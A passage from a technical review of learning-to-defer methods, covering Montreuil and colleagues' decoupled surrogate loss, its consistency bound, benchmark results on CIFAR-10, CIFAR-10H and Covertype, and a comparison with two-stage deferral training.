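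### One output for the classes and one for each expert

Montreuil and colleagues' own proposal, published in April 2026, removes this link. Their decoupled surrogate gives the classes an ordinary softmax, $\hat\eta_k$, and gives each expert a separate score, which a logistic function (sigmoid) turns into an estimate $\hat\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1. With $t_j=\mathbf 1[m_j=y]$, the loss is

$$-\log\hat\eta_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[t_j\log\hat\alpha_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-\hat\alpha_j)\Big].$$

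If the highest $\hat\eta_k$ is at least the highest $\hat\alpha_j$, the system makes its own prediction. Otherwise, it defers to the expert with the highest $\hat\alpha_j$. For other costs between 0 and 1, $1-c_j$ replaces $t_j$.

The slope for class $k$ is $\hat\eta_k-\mathbf 1[k=y]$, as in ordinary classification. The slope for expert $j$ is $(\lambda/J)(\hat\alpha_j-t_j)$, so a correct answer always raises that expert's score, whatever the other experts do. For the first X-ray, the minimizing values are the true probabilities, and adding ten copies of the general doctor would not change any of them.

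The one-versus-all loss already had separate slopes, but its class estimates need not sum to one during training. In an example from the paper, three classes have estimates of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69, and the best expert has 0.70. The system predicts because 0.77 exceeds 0.70, but the three classes cannot all be that likely. A softmax might give the classes 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the system would then defer.

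### The proof and the number of experts

The consistency proof has four steps. First, at a fixed input the excess surrogate loss $t$ splits into one part for the classes and one for each expert:

$$t=\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,\hat\eta)+\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_j\,\|\,\hat\alpha_j).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using an estimated probability instead of the true one.

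Second, if every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, the option the system picks is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one. To pick a worse option, the system must overestimate that option, underestimate the best one, or both, and each error is at most $\epsilon$.

Third, Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a small error. For an expert, the error is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and therefore at most $\sqrt{Jt/(2\lambda)}$. For the classes, Montreuil and colleagues use the limit $\sqrt{2t}$. Doubling the larger of the two gives the constant mentioned earlier:

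$$\text{excess deferral loss}\le\max\Big\{2\sqrt2,\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\Big\}\sqrt{t}.$$

Finally, the square root is concave, so the same bound holds on average over all inputs.

The limit for the classes can be tighter, with $\sqrt2$ in place of $2\sqrt2$. A single class probability is off by at most half the total difference between the two distributions, so its error is at most $\sqrt{t/2}$. With $\lambda/J=\tfrac12$, the setting in most of the experiments, the tighter limit lowers the constant from 2.83 to 2.

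The constant does not grow with $J$ if $\lambda/J$, the weight of each expert, stays fixed. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the constant eventually grows like $\sqrt J$. But fixing $\lambda/J$ adds a full new term to the loss for every expert, so $t$ can grow instead. Suppose the class probabilities are exact, each expert's divergence is 0.001, and $\lambda/J=\tfrac12$. With eight experts, $t=0.004$ and the improved bound is 0.13. With 32 experts, $t=0.016$ and the bound doubles to 0.25, although the constant is the same. The gradient of the decoupled surrogate is a stronger argument for using it.

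### Tests with redundant and human experts

On CIFAR-10, Montreuil and colleagues simulated experts with accuracies of 70%, 69%, 68% and so on. Whenever a weaker expert was right, all the stronger ones were right too, so adding weaker experts provided no new correct answers. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system and of its predictor alone, averaged over four runs.

| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Predictor, 8 experts | Predictor, 32 experts |
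|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Additive log loss | 81.5% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Linear loss of 2025 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

Only the decoupled surrogate did better than a classifier with no experts. With 32 experts, the asymmetric softmax produced a poor predictor. The additive log loss still produced a fairly good one, but the resulting system deferred 69.5% of images to experts who were right at most 70% of the time.

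The test was also easy for the decoupled surrogate. An expert's accuracy did not depend on the image, so the best rule was to defer whenever the predictor's confidence was below 70%. One could add this threshold to an ordinary classifier after training, but the comparison did not include any two-stage method. The figures may be slightly optimistic because they come from the same validation images that Montreuil and colleagues used to choose $\lambda/J$ and the best version of each network.

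In a second experiment, Montreuil and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which about 2,700 crowd workers labeled the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They froze a trained network and fitted only a final linear layer, with 5, 10 or 20 randomly chosen annotators as experts. The next table shows the results for 20 annotators, averaged over five draws.

| Loss | System accuracy | Images the predictor kept |
|---|---|---|
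| Decoupled | 96.1% | 53.0% |
| One-versus-all | 95.6% | 33.5% |
| PiCCE | 95.3% | 39.9% |
| Additive log loss | 95.1% | 18.3% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 94.9% | 0.2% |
| Linear loss of 2025 | 94.8% | 0% |
| Classifier without experts | 88.8% | 100% |

The deferral methods differ little in accuracy, and the standard deviations are between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. With five annotators, the decoupled surrogate led the next best losses by only 0.1 points. Its clearer advantage was leaving less work for people.

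Montreuil and colleagues also filled in missing annotator labels with estimates, since some annotators had labeled as few as 200 of the 10,000 images. They report $\lambda=\tfrac12$ for this experiment. If $\lambda$ is the total weight rather than the weight per expert, the constant in the published bound for 20 annotators is 8.9 instead of 2.8.

The third test used Covertype, a data set for predicting forest type from maps and terrain measurements, with five trained models as experts. The decoupled system was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a classifier without experts. But its own predictor was 94.1% accurate, so deferring 29% of the inputs lowered the system's accuracy. One possible reason is that the experts had learned from the same training examples as the system, which would make them look more reliable on those examples than they are on new data.

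### Later work

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published reply to the decoupled surrogate and no independent test of it. In October, Liu, Regol and colleagues still called the 2025 analysis by Mao and colleagues the most general consistency analysis of deferral they knew of. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (November 2026) starts from the 2020 softmax loss for one expert.

In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (May 2026), Soen, Thobaben and colleagues leave the model unchanged and consider two hypothetical reweightings of the data, one toward examples the model handles well and the other toward examples the expert handles well. The ratio between the two reweighted distributions determines when to defer. One version of this rule reduces to Chow's rule, and another takes the expert's performance into account. Like other two-stage methods, the method cannot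 cause the predictor to underfit.

### Joint training that amounts to two stages

In the decoupled surrogate, the gradient for each class score does not depend on the experts. So if the class and expert outputs share no trainable parameters, single-stage training splits into separate problems that can be solved in any order, and the predictor is the same as one trained with cross-entropy in a first stage. CIFAR-10H comes close to this case because the shared network was frozen. The decoupled predictor's accuracy there was 88.9–89.2%, compared with 88.8–88.9% for the classifier without experts. When the outputs share trainable layers, as on CIFAR-10 and Covertype, the experts can still influence the predictor through those layers.

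The decoupled surrogate therefore does not remove the gap between staged and joint training in restricted classes. This does not contradict its bound, which compares the system with the best measurable functions. In the earlier two-group example, the predictor learns a probability of 0.6 for label 0 and 0.4 for label 1. The system defers group A to the expert and predicts label 0 on group B, so its loss is again 0.4 instead of zero.

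The decoupled system can even do worse than ordinary two-stage training. If a second expert is right on half of group B, the decoupled system compares that expert's accuracy of 0.5 with the predictor's confidence of 0.6 and leaves the input to the predictor, so its loss stays at 0.4. The two-stage surrogate of 2023 instead uses the frozen predictor's actual mistakes. Because the predictor is always wrong on B, a rejector that can tell the groups apart learns to defer to the second expert there, which reduces the loss to 0.2.

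A two-stage version of the decoupled idea avoids this problem. After freezing the predictor, one can train $J+1$ separate sigmoids, one to estimate the probability that the predictor is right and one for each expert, and choose the option with the highest estimate. Let $t$ be the total excess of the $J+1$ binary log losses over their lowest possible values. By the argument above, picking option $i$ when option $k$ is best loses at most

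$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_i/2}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_k/2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_i+\mathrm{KL}_k}\ \le\ \sqrt t.$$

The rejector is therefore Bayes-consistent for any frozen predictor, however the experts' answers overlap. Correct experts do not lower each other's scores, and an example does not count more toward one option when others are also right. A restricted rejector class may still keep $t$ well above zero.

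This is essentially the method Raghu and colleagues used in 2019. It is also very close to the plain binary cross-entropy that, in Sun and colleagues' chest X-ray study, did better than a loss based on the 2023 surrogate.
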